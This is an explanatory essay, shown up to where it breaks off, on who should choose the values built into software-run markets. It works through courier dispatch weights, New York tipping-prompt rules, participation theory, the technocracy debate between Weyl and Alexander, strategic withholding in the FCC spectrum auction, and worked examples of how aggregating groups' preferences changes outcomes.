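# Who should set the values of AI-mediated markets, and how that choice shapes outcomes

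## How values enter a market run by software

Many markets now run on software. A taxi app sets the fare and picks the driver, and an online shop's ranking program puts one seller's offer above another's. Hospitals and school authorities use similar programs to allocate donated organs and school places without using prices. An AI-mediated market is any market or allocation system in which software sets prices, matches parties, ranks offers or trades on people's behalf. An estimated 43 million people in the European Union work through such systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026).

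Every market run by software follows rules that favour some goals over others. A taxi app can aim for short waits or steady earnings for drivers, and past a certain point more of one means less of the other. Market design, the branch of economics that deals with the rules of markets, auctions and matching systems, offers methods for reaching a goal once someone has set it. Who should set it is a separate question. Engineers and economists could do so on their own, or share the task with sociologists, artists, representatives of the public and the people who work in the market or pay for it.

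A few terms recur in this debate. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) treats a value as a property that is desirable in a given kind of thing. Value specification turns what people care about into something a system can follow, such as a weight, a rule or a written instruction. The result is often an objective, the quantity that builders tell a system to maximize. A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system, works in it, pays for it or is affected by it. Elicitation means drawing out stakeholders' priorities, for example through interviews or paired choices, and aggregation means combining those priorities into one ranking, weight or rule.

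Much can go wrong when values are specified as rules. "Fair to couriers" could mean equal earnings per hour or equal waits between orders, and a rule that delivers one may not deliver the other. Values also conflict with each other. Yurrita and colleagues arrange them in a circle to show these conflicts, placing privacy opposite explainability, for instance.

### One delivery platform, setting by setting

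Values enter at seven points: who may take part, what the system measures, the objective, the matching or pricing rule, the information each side sees, the instructions given to AI agents, and the route for complaints and revision. Meal delivery apps such as DoorDash and Uber Eats are a useful example.

The operator has to decide which couriers can log in. Open enrolment lets anyone who passes an identity check start the same day, which helps newcomers and customers who order at busy times. A capped roster gives couriers already on the app more orders per hour but shuts others out. The difference is large where waiting is unpaid. Gig workers told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 percent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on app-based work, cites evidence that account holders in several member states rent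 their accounts to undocumented migrants and minors. A strict identity check would protect those people from exploitation but would also end their income.

Yurrita and colleagues count the choice of what data to collect, and how, as value-laden in itself. An operator measuring working time, for example, can count only the minutes from accepting an order to handing it over, or all the time a courier is logged in and available. John Horton, DoorDash's head of North America public policy, used the narrower count when he told The Independent that the firm's New York couriers average almost $30 an hour "while on delivery" (*New Yorkers now tip DoorDash just 76 cents per order*). Where waiting is unpaid, a courier who makes $30 an hour on delivery and waits for 40 percent of the shift averages $18 an hour over the whole shift. Paying only for delivery time keeps fees down and avoids paying people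 who log in and refuse every order. Paying for all logged-in time helps couriers in slow hours and gives the operator a reason not to sign up more couriers than it needs.

Delays raise the same issue. In *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* (2026), Kambria Dumesnil, a technology-policy researcher who delivered food for several months from November 2024, describes losing ratings and earnings because of slow restaurants and a train crossing. Customers experience the total delivery time, which is a fair reason to measure it, but couriers control only part of it.

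The objective is where the trade-off takes numerical form. Suppose an order comes in while two couriers are free. Ana is 4 minutes from the restaurant and has waited 2 minutes for work. Ben is 7 minutes away and has waited 20. If the operator wants speed alone, Ana gets the order. If the operator also wants to spread the work, it can give each courier a composite score, a single number made by weighting and adding several attributes:

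score = minutes to the restaurant − *w* × minutes already waited

The order goes to the courier with the lower score. Ana's score is 4 − 2*w* and Ben's is 7 − 20*w*, so Ben gets the order when *w* exceeds 1/6, which means that six minutes of a courier's waiting count for more than one minute of the customer's. At *w* = 0.1, Ana gets the order. Raising *w* to 0.2 gives it to Ben, which ends his idle spell but makes the customer wait three minutes longer. No amount of delivery data can determine the right *w*, so somebody has to choose it, even if only by leaving it at zero. If customers and couriers would choose different values, somebody also has to decide how to combine them.

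Values also enter through the pay rule. Pay per order suits couriers who are quick and choosy, and it keeps customers' fees low. An hourly floor moves money towards couriers who work the slow hours. New York City began to enforce a floor in December 2023. Couriers had been earning $11.12 an hour with tips, according to the city's 2022 study. The floor reached $21.44 in spring 2025, and The Independent puts the rise in couriers' total pay at $1.2 billion. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026) reports that the apps raised their service fees to cover the new rate, so customers paid for at least some of the increase. These are before-and-after figures for a single city, so they cannot separate the floor's effect from that of other changes in the trade.

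The same episode includes an unusually clear example of a choice about information. In the week the floor took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tip prompt from checkout to a screen shown afterwards. The average tip fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery Worker Tipping Report*. It later fell to $0.76, compared with $2.17 on apps with a tip option at checkout, and the department estimated the couriers' total loss at $554 million in *DCWP Report Shows Uber and DoorDash Drove $550 Million in Delivery Worker Pay Losses*. Moving the prompt favours customers who want a low upfront price, and operators who want to show them one, at the couriers' expense. Horton defended the change by arguing that people tip after many kinds of service, and that New Yorkers had already paid for the couriers' raise.

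The screen probably does not explain the whole fall. The pay floor and the higher fees arrived at the same time, and either could make customers less generous. Even the apps with a prompt at checkout averaged well under the earlier $3.66, though their customers may be different people. Better evidence came when the city reversed the setting. The department's *Delivery App Report* explains that since 26 January 2026, apps have had to offer a tip option of at least 10 percent before or during checkout. Tips had averaged $1.18 in the four weeks before that date, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*. They have since doubled, and couriers are on pace for an extra $184 million a year, according to the NYC Central Labor Council, a federation of unions. Where the prompt appears clearly affects how much customers tip,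 but the projected gain is less than half of the $390 million a year that the city forecast on the assumption that the apps would prompt New Yorkers for tips as they do customers elsewhere.

On the separate screen that couriers see, Dumesnil got limited information about each order and a few seconds to accept it. Showing more detail lets couriers turn down bad trips, but it makes meals less likely to reach addresses that few couriers would choose.

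Values now also enter markets through the instructions given to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as bidding, bargaining or setting prices, for a person or firm. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on its user's more pressing requests. A delivery platform could likewise have an agent bargain with couriers over pay. The operator might tell it to pay each courier the least that courier will accept, which saves money for the firm and perhaps for customers, or to pay everyone the same for the same trip, which protects couriers who cannot afford to refuse low offers. Experiments would be needed to show how much such instructions change prices. Couriers could use agents too, and their pay might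 then depend on how capable those agents are. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

The remaining choice is which mistakes to risk. Suspending an account on the first report of trouble stops a dangerous courier quickly, while waiting for a person to review the case protects couriers from false reports, which seem to be common. Dumesnil cites a 2025 Human Rights Watch survey in which over a third of gig workers had lost access to an account at least once, with nearly half of those cases later found to be errors. The EU directive leans towards the courier. It bans firing by algorithm and provides for human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. People also need a way to seek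 changes to the rules, and they can hardly do so without knowing the rules exist. In Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, twelve organisations ask Just Eat Takeaway, Uber and Deliveroo for a public register of the algorithms that manage their workers.

### Being consulted, sharing the decision, holding a veto

On a delivery app, the operator controls most of these settings, within legal limits. The operator can consult other people before deciding, or they can share the decision through seats or votes, or hold a veto, which lets them stop a change but not make one. For example, couriers' representatives might comment on a plan to cut the weight *w*, sit on the committee that sets it, or have the power to block the cut, though a veto would not help couriers who want *w* raised.

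The EU directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce an automated system or change one substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice. Self-employed couriers get the directive's rights to transparency and human review, but not the right to consultation. A ruling on employment status therefore affects who is consulted about the algorithm, as well as sick pay and minimum wages. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444.

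The usual yardstick for such arrangements is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranks the ways American officials involved poor residents in urban programmes by how much power the residents had over the result. The ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials set out to educate or cure the residents. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may hear, speak and even advise while officials keep the decision. Residents have real power on the top three rungs, and it increases from partnership to delegated power to citizen control.

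Arnstein's cases, which illustrate the three roles, come largely from Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. In New Haven, officials asked a hostile meeting to vote by show of hands on a health clinic and called this participation in planning. In Philadelphia, residents forced their way into a partnership. Their organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for its work, including its own staff. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. Because the residents' members could be outvoted, the power to hold up a plan was probably worth more than the seats. Arnstein ranks an outright citizen veto higher, under delegated power, and adds that city councils kept a final veto. Of the first seventy-five cities in the programme, only about fifteen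 had come to share power to any significant degree, and in all but one of these, angry residents brought the change about.

The ladder leaves out a good deal, some of which Arnstein acknowledges. Neither residents nor officials are a single bloc, there may really be 150 levels of participation, and the typology does not analyse obstacles such as officials' racism and paternalism or residents' lack of organisation and technical knowledge. In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, a paper on health services, Tritter and McCallum object that focusing only on power limits and undermines efforts to involve users.

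One of Arnstein's own examples supports them. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a cheque, so the planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, but it changed the project's goal. The ladder is also harder to apply to markets because it has two sides, the powerful and the powerless, whereas a delivery app has couriers, customers, restaurants and an operator. If couriers fully controlled *w*, they would be on the top rung, while customers might be on the bottom one.

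### Whether software can hold a value

Saying that values "enter" a market through software assumes that software can contain them, which philosophers dispute. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that artefacts can embody values, and that designers' intentions largely explain how. Van de Poel also distinguishes the value designers build into a system from the value people realise by using it, and he recommends redesigning the system repeatedly. The opposing view is that values are what people consider important, and that code cannot consider anything important. On this view, what people call fair or biased is the joint effect of the code, its users and the institutions around them.

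Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied how a social network distributed a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for science and technology jobs. Fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers of consumer goods prize young women as an audience and bid more for their attention, so the job advertisement tended to lose those auctions. The code contained no gender bias, but a defender of embodied values can reply that someone chose to sell attention by auction, and that an auction favours advertisers with money over an even spread of job offers.

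The weight *w* can be read in the same two ways. Suppose couriers learn that waiting raises their priority, and some begin to log in early and sit idle. The same code now rewards idling, which nobody intended. Under Van de Poel's distinction, which handles this case well enough, *w* still embodies fairness but no longer realises it. His opponents can answer that the embodied fairness was only ever the designers' intention.

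The question of who decides remains on either account. If software can embody a value, someone chooses the one that *w* embodies. If only people and institutions hold values, *w* is just a number, but someone still sets it, and someone also sets the contract, the pay floor and the complaints procedure that together give it its effect. The second account therefore involves more decisions, and couriers would gain little from a seat on a committee that sets only *w*.

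## The arguments for and against widening the design group

Couriers might deserve a seat on the committee that sets *w* because they know things the engineers do not, or because the committee's choice binds them. A platform that only wants couriers' knowledge can interview them and then decide alone, but if couriers have a right to a say, it should give them some power over the result. Other arguments for widening the group concern the vagueness of words like "fair", the way economic models alter the markets they describe, and artists' ability to reveal assumptions.

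### What people in the market know

Every model leaves out some facts. If people in a market know some of them, and a rule made without them will misfire, those people should help make the rule. This argument also needs the premise that the facts will not reach the designers otherwise, which Weyl (2019) adds in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*. Weyl, an economist who designs markets, points out that experts collect the public's views as likes, bets and votes but talk to one another in papers and seminars, so they apparently do not believe that likes and votes can convey everything worth knowing.

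The train crossing that lowered Dumesnil's ratings and earnings is a fact of this kind. The platform recorded a late order, and only the courier knew that a train was in the way. An engineer could probably add the crossing to the map in an afternoon, but only if someone mentions it. After that, giving couriers a vote would add nothing. The argument from knowledge supports asking people early, and letting them answer in their own words, more than it supports sharing the decision with them.

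The case for widening the group also has to meet the objection that participants are often uninformed. A courier knows her own waits but not what a higher *w* would do to waiting times across the city. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), cites research on diagnosing psychosis in which an algorithm beat doctors, and doctors who used it to supplement their own judgement still usually did worse than the algorithm alone. Alexander does not know whether this carries over to social decisions. For some of them it may not, because researchers can score a diagnosis as right or wrong but can't score a choice of *w* that way. The finding is a good reason not to let couriers overrule the app's estimate of travel time, but it has little bearing on how much a courier's wait should count.

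### Who the rules bind

One argument for widening the design group is that people should have a say in rules that bind them. A platform's rules can end a courier's income, so by this argument couriers should share in the decision even if they have nothing to teach the engineers. One objection is that couriers agreed to the app's terms and can leave. This objection is stronger when people have somewhere else to go. A courier who can switch to a rival with a different pay rule has some influence by leaving, but a patient waiting for a donated organ usually has no other system to try.

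It is hard to give people a say, even when everyone agrees they should have one. Alexander imagines a drug regulator that has a plan for cigarettes and wants democratic feedback on it. The agency could put out a suggestion box, invite random smokers to headquarters, or decide that the public has already had its say because elected officials appointed the agency's director. Experts who design public markets usually rely on that kind of delegation, which gives them real authority, though hardly anyone will change their vote over one auction rule.

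The people who do take part may also be a poor sample of those affected. Alexander writes that when planners around San Francisco ask for residents' views, residents usually oppose any building nearby, and the result is a housing crisis. The people who would have lived in the unbuilt homes had as much at stake as the neighbours, but they were not at the meeting. Similarly, couriers already on a delivery app might well vote to cap the number of couriers, while the people shut out by the cap would have no vote.

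Even a vote among everyone affected can go badly for a minority. Alexander's example is the desegregation of American schools, which nine unelected judges ordered against strong and sometimes violent local opposition. Weyl, in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, replies that this leaves out decades of activism for desegregation. Both descriptions are accurate, since local majorities opposed desegregation, a minority had organised for it, and the court sided with the minority. The legitimacy argument therefore needs a limit on what a majority may decide. On a delivery app, the limit could be a pay floor that no vote can remove.

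### Choosing a meaning for "fair"

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that vague words such as "safe" and "fair" can each be given several exact meanings, which help different people, and that no formula can determine which is right. Choosing a meaning is therefore a political act, and the people with a stake in the choice should help make it.

Dobbe and colleagues sort responses to vagueness using the old puzzle of how many grains of sand you can take from a heap before it stops being one. Epistemicists hold that an exact number exists but we don't know it. Designers who think about values this way try to learn people's true preferences from their behaviour. Ontic incomparabilists hold that there is no objective basis for preferring one cut-off to another. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with the belief that no single scheme can rank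 all human values, and with refusal, in which people reject a system outright. Semantic indeterminists hold that a heap is whatever a community of speakers agrees to call one, so two communities can draw the line differently without either being wrong. The paper's example of this view is research on algorithmic fairness, which tests for equitable outcomes and has many rival definitions of fairness.

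An epistemicist might set *w* by studying how much pay couriers give up to avoid waiting. An incomparabilist would doubt that any exchange rate between a courier's waiting time and a customer's cold dinner means much. A semantic indeterminist would say that couriers and customers can disagree about a fair *w* while both use the word "fair" correctly.

Dobbe and colleagues find all three responses incomplete. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, but they matter to a similar degree. Choosing between such options is a hard choice, and it becomes political when people with different interests and unequal power face it together. Developers should therefore provide channels for dissent that let people challenge the definition instead of rating the service under it.

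If no technical fact settles what "fair" means, engineers have no special authority to decide it, but so far no one else has it either. The firm's owners, a regulator or a city council could all claim the choice. The conclusion that couriers should take part therefore depends on the legitimacy argument as well as the claim that the choice is political.

Sharing a hard choice can also make it unclear who is responsible. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to anticipate conflicts and resolve them through feedback, rather than choose on stakeholders' behalf. If a courier's pay then collapses, the engineers might say that a committee chose *w*, and the committee might say that the engineers advised it. Part of a remedy is what Dobbe and colleagues call a commitment, a pledge from developers to stakeholders about how they intend a system to operate. Couriers can hold developers to a pledge, but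 they could not learn from it whom to blame if the pledge itself was a bad idea. The committee would therefore also need to publish who proposed each setting and who voted for it.

### Models that change their markets

Sociologists of finance have their own reason to want a place in market design. They argue that economics partly shapes the economy it describes, an effect they call performativity. The best-known case comes from *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003), a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange.

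In its simplest form, an option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a set date. The Black–Scholes–Merton model calculates its value from the share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility. Suppose a share costs $100, pays no dividends and has volatility of 20 percent a year. If the interest rate is zero, an option to buy the share for $100 in a year is worth $7.97 under the model. If the option trades at $9, a trader who trusts the model will sell it, buy 0.54 of a share to offset the risk, adjust that holding as the share price moves, and expect to keep about a dollar. When many traders do this, their selling pushes the option's price down towards $7.97. Market prices then fit the model well, partly because traders used it.

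Trading on price gaps like this is called arbitrage, and MacKenzie and Millo give it as one reason for the theory's success. They add that markets changed in ways that made the model's assumptions more accurate. Economics had also helped make such exchanges possible by restoring the legitimacy that derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on the price of something else) had lost in the first half of the twentieth century. According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003), the derivatives market was tiny in 1970 and many modern contracts were illegal. By December 2002 the total outstanding was $165.6 trillion, or about $27,000 for every person alive.

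Those figures don't measure the model's effect on the market. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, concludes that traders were already valuing and hedging options before the model arrived, and that it formalised and refined what they did. He treats the opening of the exchanges as a direct cause of the boom in trading and the model as a lesser factor. Brisset dates the model's empirical success to 1973–1987. According to Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, traders began to allow for further crashes after October 1987, when major indices fell about 20 percent in a day, and option prices stopped following the original model.

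Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that weak versions of performativity are trivially true, because people make markets and so their ideas affect markets. The most extreme version, which MacKenzie calls the "crude claim", is that any formula would have worked if sufficiently authoritative people had proposed it. The break after 1987 counts against this claim, since traders still knew the model and had plenty of reason to keep using one that worked.

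The remaining argument is modest but useful to a market designer. An operator that tests a new *w* on last year's records assumes that couriers will not change their behaviour in response, so someone should watch how people respond once the rule is live. That person need not be a sociologist. As Weyl recounts, the economist Robert Lucas similarly argued that when governments used past links between inflation and employment to steer the economy, their policies changed the behaviour behind those links. But sociologists use long interviews and direct observation, which can reveal why couriers changed their behaviour as well as how much.

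### What artists might notice

People find it hard to see assumptions that everyone around them shares. Artists have practice in making familiar things look strange and in imagining uses for a technology that its engineers never considered, so a design team that includes an artist should catch assumptions and find possibilities it would otherwise miss. For example, an artist might film a courier's unpaid wait and show it uncut to the team whose formula gives waiting a weight of zero.

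The argument is plausible but thinly supported. Weyl lists some designs that ordinary people found easy to understand, including early Apple computers, property websites with posted prices and a blister pack that helps check whether patients take their medicine. He says all of them came from places where engineers had to work closely with "creative, humanistic" colleagues. But he does not compare them with projects that had such colleagues and failed, or that succeeded without them. His examples are also about making a design clear, whereas the argument depends on artists changing what a design is for. Case reports from technical projects with artists on the team are a more direct test.

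### Starting from values that most people share

In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), John P. Nelson proposes starting from goals that the public already agrees on. He draws on the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's idea of public values, which are goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses, even when people disagree about how to reach them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90 percent supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, among other values. Over 80 percent supported privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care and the protection of minority interests. Nelson argues that laws and regulators already rely on such values, so designers of AI systems should too.

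Nelson also addresses the problem of uninformed participants. Opinions about a new technology change quickly as people learn about it, but the values behind them change slowly. He therefore prefers deliberative meetings to polls on particular policies. In these meetings, people study and discuss a technology before stating their priorities. If most people want to protect minority interests, the majority has its own reason to accept limits on what it can vote for.

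Respondents can easily agree at this level because a survey lets them support every value at once, which a market designer cannot do. Economic opportunity is a reason both to let new couriers join the app and to protect the earnings of those already on it. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what shared values mean in particular cases, and he expects areas of agreement to emerge through discussion and trial. Until then, a team can use public values to rule out some designs and decide what to check, but not to set *w*.

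### The dispute over technocracy

Weyl combines several of these arguments in his attack on technocracy, which he defines as the view that experts trained in formal methods should handle most of governance and policy while the public judges only the final outcomes. He objects that the public then has to wait for a disaster before it can correct a mistake. He wants designers to balance three qualities: optimality (how well a system performs in terms of its own model), fidelity (how closely the model matches the world), and legibility (how easily outsiders can understand and criticise the system). He says technocrats mostly disregard legibility. His examples include Brasília, which planners designed to look impressive from above, and the 2008 financial crisis, in which regulators missed dangers that were clear to people on the ground.

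Alexander replies that the same language could be used to condemn policies that worked, such as mandatory vaccination, which experts with mathematical models also imposed on a hostile public. He thinks "technocracy" conflates five separate questions, such as whether experts or the public decide, and whether a fixed mechanism or human judgement produces the answer. Brasília's architect did not build a trial village and compare it with a control village, so the city's failure is weak evidence about experts who do run experiments.

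His main defence of mechanisms is that they are meant to constrain people. Politicians who draw electoral districts by hand can shape every one to suit their party. A short algorithm that divides a state into compact districts gives its designers much less room for bias, and anyone can inspect it.

In his response, Weyl concedes that he got some facts and beliefs wrong, especially those of the communities he had criticised. He denies opposing mechanisms, which he is best known for designing, but objects to how experts introduce them. He thinks a mechanism should win acceptance through communication between people with different values and ways of speaking, and he suspects that the word "mechanism" helps one group present its reasoning as uniquely unbiased.

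The two agree more than their tone suggests. Both would accept a published score with a single weight, like the one for couriers, because a dispatcher cannot use it to favour friends and a courier can understand it well enough to challenge it. A learned model with millions of weights is also a mechanism, but few outsiders could inspect it. The two still disagree about how to choose the formula. Even compact districts depend on earlier decisions about whom to count and what "compact" means, so a mechanism still relies on human judgement, but at an earlier stage.

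### How the spectrum auction worked

Weyl says one of his examples came from his own field, and that he was exposing it around the time he wrote the essay. In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecoms, held an auction to move radio frequencies from television stations to mobile phone companies. The FCC had to buy out some stations, fit the rest into fewer channels without interference, and sell the freed frequencies. The Stanford economist Paul Milgrom led the design team through his company Auctionomics.

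In the buying half, the reverse auction, the FCC offered stations high prices for their licences and lowered the offers each round. An owner who found the price too low could quit and keep the station on the air in one of the remaining channels. When those channels had no room left for a station, its price stopped falling. In the selling half, phone companies bid prices up. A clearing target, the amount of spectrum to move, linked the two halves. According to *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017), the FCC kept shrinking the target until the phone companies' bids covered the cost of buying and moving stations. The target fell from 126 megahertz to 84. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) reports that phone companies paid $19.6 billion and stations received $10.1 billion.

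The weak point was the assumption that each owner had only one station. Such an owner could do no better than bid the station's true value, but an owner with several stations could gain by withholding one from the auction. Suppose a city has four stations but only two remaining channels, and any station can use either channel. The FCC must then buy two stations.

| Station | Value as a business | Four separate owners | One firm owns A and B and withholds B |
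|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10m | Sells for $50m | Sells for $80m |
| B | $30m | Sells for $50m | Stays on the air |
| C | $50m | Stays on the air | Sells for $80m |
| D | $80m | Stays on the air | Stays on the air |
| The FCC pays | | $100m | $160m |

With separate owners, D quits when the price falls to $80 million and C quits at $50 million. That fills both channels, so A and B sell for $50 million each. If one firm owns A and B and withholds B, B and D fill the two channels and the price stops at $80 million. The firm ends up with $80 million and a station worth $30 million, a total of $110 million instead of $100 million. C's owner also gains, because C sells for $80 million in B's place, even though C is worth more than B as a television station.

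In practice, 180 of the 482 owners of stations in the main television band held more than one, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary by the same economists. Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. They sold 19 in the auction and another 26 soon afterwards, generally making large profits on the first group and losses on the second. The economists think this looks more like withholding than simple resale.

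Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the cost by valuing every eligible station from data on its business, then simulating the auction with truthful and strategic bidding. Strategic bidding raised total payouts by 13.5 percent at the final target of 84 megahertz, and by 42.4 percent at the opening target of 126. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as the others. These figures come from a simplified simulation, which predicted much lower payouts than the real auction produced. The economists attribute much of the gap to cautious assumptions and think they probably understated the effect.

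### What Weyl and Milgrom disagree about

In a 2020 ProMarket article, Weyl called the broadcast incentive auction a mass privatisation of a public resource. He said it had enriched private equity firms and cleared too little spectrum, but admitted that some of his facts might be wrong. Milgrom (2020), in *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, accused him of inventing a conspiracy. The two had recently co-authored *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*.

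Milgrom and Weyl agree that an early version of the rules included dynamic reserve prices, which would have limited the power of firms with several stations in one market, and that the final version did not. Milgrom says that pressure from hedge funds and other investors got rid of them. The same investors failed to remove "pops scoring", which lowered prices for stations that reached fewer people. In his answer, Weyl asks what evidence there is that pops scoring limited withholding. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found in simulations that the FCC's scoring significantly reduced the total cost of buying spectrum, but this result doesn't show whether pops scoring limited withholding.

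The cost to taxpayers is in dispute. Milgrom attributes about $100 million of the hedge funds' profits to the alleged withholding, a small fraction of one percent of the tens of billions in value that the auction created. The later estimate of 13.5 percent covers all station owners, while Milgrom counted only the funds. If strategic bidding raised the real payouts by that much, it accounts for about $1.2 billion of the $10.1 billion. Either way, the money was a transfer from taxpayers to owners, so comparing it with the total value created doesn't show whether taxpayers got a good price. The comparison does show that the auction was worth holding, which Doraszelski and colleagues accept, calling the auction a triumph of market design.

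Weyl and Milgrom also disagree about whether withholding reduced the amount of spectrum sold. Weyl considers the sale of 84 megahertz out of 126 a shortfall, though he allows that weak demand from phone companies could explain it. Milgrom says that the auction moved exactly as many channels as buyers' and sellers' values justified, and that the funds' bidding did not affect the number. Weyl asks how Milgrom can know this if withholding distorts what sellers appear to want. The simulation paper says only that withholding may have reduced the supply.

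The remaining dispute is about conflicts of interest. The economist Peter Cramton, a former business associate of Milgrom's, advised a company controlled by Michael Dell's investment firm. The company spent $61.6 million on stations and took in $441 million from the auction, according to ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure?* (2020), which adds that the critics alleged nothing illegal. Milgrom answers that interested parties could speak to his team about the auction only at the FCC, and that summaries of those conversations are public. Stefano Feltri, who wrote a companion article to Weyl's, argues that this misses the main issue, which is that academic collaborators had business interests on supposedly opposite sides.

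### Too little participation, or too much lobbying

Weyl would have preferred wider public involvement. He compares interference between stations to one building blocking another's view, a problem that cities handle through zoning hearings, courts and bargaining. Milgrom objects that this would have been costly and slow, because officials would have needed lengthy hearings to decide which stations should close and what to pay them, while demand for mobile data was doubling every year. He likens finding new channels for the remaining stations to solving a 2,000-by-2,000 Sudoku, and asks whether Weyl would plan a NASA launch by the same process. Weyl asks whether dividing up spectrum is more like launching a missile or allocating land in a city, and whether a process that took ten years was really the fastest available. *Henderson WSJ Op Ed on 2020 Nobel Prize* also favors the auction, but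 notes Milgrom's potential conflict of interest.

Each comparison fits part of the job. Software is better than a public meeting at fitting stations into channels. But there are also political questions, such as whether station owners should receive billions for giving up public frequencies and how much of that money the public should keep. Congress partly answered them when it authorised the auction in 2012, although Weyl says politicians and the public hardly debated the plan.

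The auction went ahead without the safeguard even though speculation was already a known concern. The trade press began to report on the station purchases in 2011, and a congressman asked the FCC about speculation in 2014, two years before the auction opened. The experts had already proposed dynamic reserve prices, but outsiders who took part in the process had them removed. In the one episode that both men describe the same way, participation probably made the rules worse for taxpayers.

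This lobbying succeeded partly because participation was so one-sided. Station owners each had millions of dollars at stake and could afford to hire economists. A loss of $1.2 billion comes to about $4 for each American, so hardly anyone else had a reason to get involved, and more publicity might not have changed that. A paid advocate for taxpayers and phone users, with staff who could run the simulations, would have had a better chance. The residents' organisation in Philadelphia also had money for staff, as well as the power to hold up a plan.

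Such an advocate could have asked for a rule that Doraszelski and colleagues tested, which stops owners from withdrawing only the stations that are unlikely to earn large payouts. The rule removed between 71 and 89 percent of the increase from strategic bidding. In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, they are less sure that it would survive legal challenges, which station owners would have good reason to bring.

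## Formal theory: from several groups' values to one rule

When customers and couriers want different dispatch rules, the arithmetic a platform uses to combine their answers can change who gets the work.

### One order, two ways of counting

Two couriers are free when an order comes in. The platform scores each from 0 to 1 on speed, meaning how soon they could deliver, and on need, meaning how short of work they have been that day. Courier A scores 0.9 on speed and 0.3 on need. Courier B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Let *w* now stand for the weight on speed, with the rest going to need:

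score = *w* × speed + (1 − *w*) × need

A's score is 0.3 + 0.6*w* and B's is 0.8 − 0.3*w*. The two are equal when 0.9*w* = 0.5, so A gets the order if *w* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Below that, B gets it.

The platform asks 100 people what *w* should be. Seventy customers say 0.7, twenty couriers say 0.3 and ten restaurant owners say 0.5. If every person counts equally, the average is (70 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.60, and A gets the order. If every group counts equally, the average is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50, and B gets it. Nobody changed their mind between the two calculations. Other simple rules split in the same way:

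| Rule | Each person counts equally | Each group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.60: A wins | 0.50: B wins |
| Median (middle) weight | 0.70: A wins | 0.50: B wins |
| Vote between A and B | 70 to 30: A wins | 1 to 2: B wins |

Counting people equally follows the principle of one person, one vote. The argument for counting groups equally is that a customer risks a lukewarm dinner while a courier risks the day's income, so a headcount understates what couriers have at stake. But equal weight for groups also gives each restaurant owner seven times the influence of a customer, which is hard to justify by what owners have at stake. Whoever draws the groups can also change the result. If the platform splits its customers into three age bands and gives each band a full share, the average rises to 0.58 and A wins again.

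Even a platform that counts persons has to decide which persons to count. Suppose all the couriers and restaurant owners answer the survey, but only 39 of the 70 customers do. The average falls just below 5/9, and B gets the order. If 40 customers had answered, A would have got it.

### Weights from paired comparisons

Few people could say offhand that speed deserves a weight of 0.7. The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, calculates weights from people's answers to easier questions. American transplant officials used it to ask the public about priorities for donated kidneys.

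Respondents compare two criteria at a time. They say which matters more and by how much, on a scale that runs from 1 (equally important) through 3 (moderately more), 5 (strongly more) and 7 (very strongly more) to 9 (extremely more). Suppose the platform adds low fuel use as a third criterion. One customer judges speed 3 times as important as need and 4 times as important as fuel use, and need twice as important as fuel use. These answers and their reciprocals fill a matrix, *M*, in which each row compares one criterion with all three:

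| | Speed | Need | Fuel use | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Need | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.238 |
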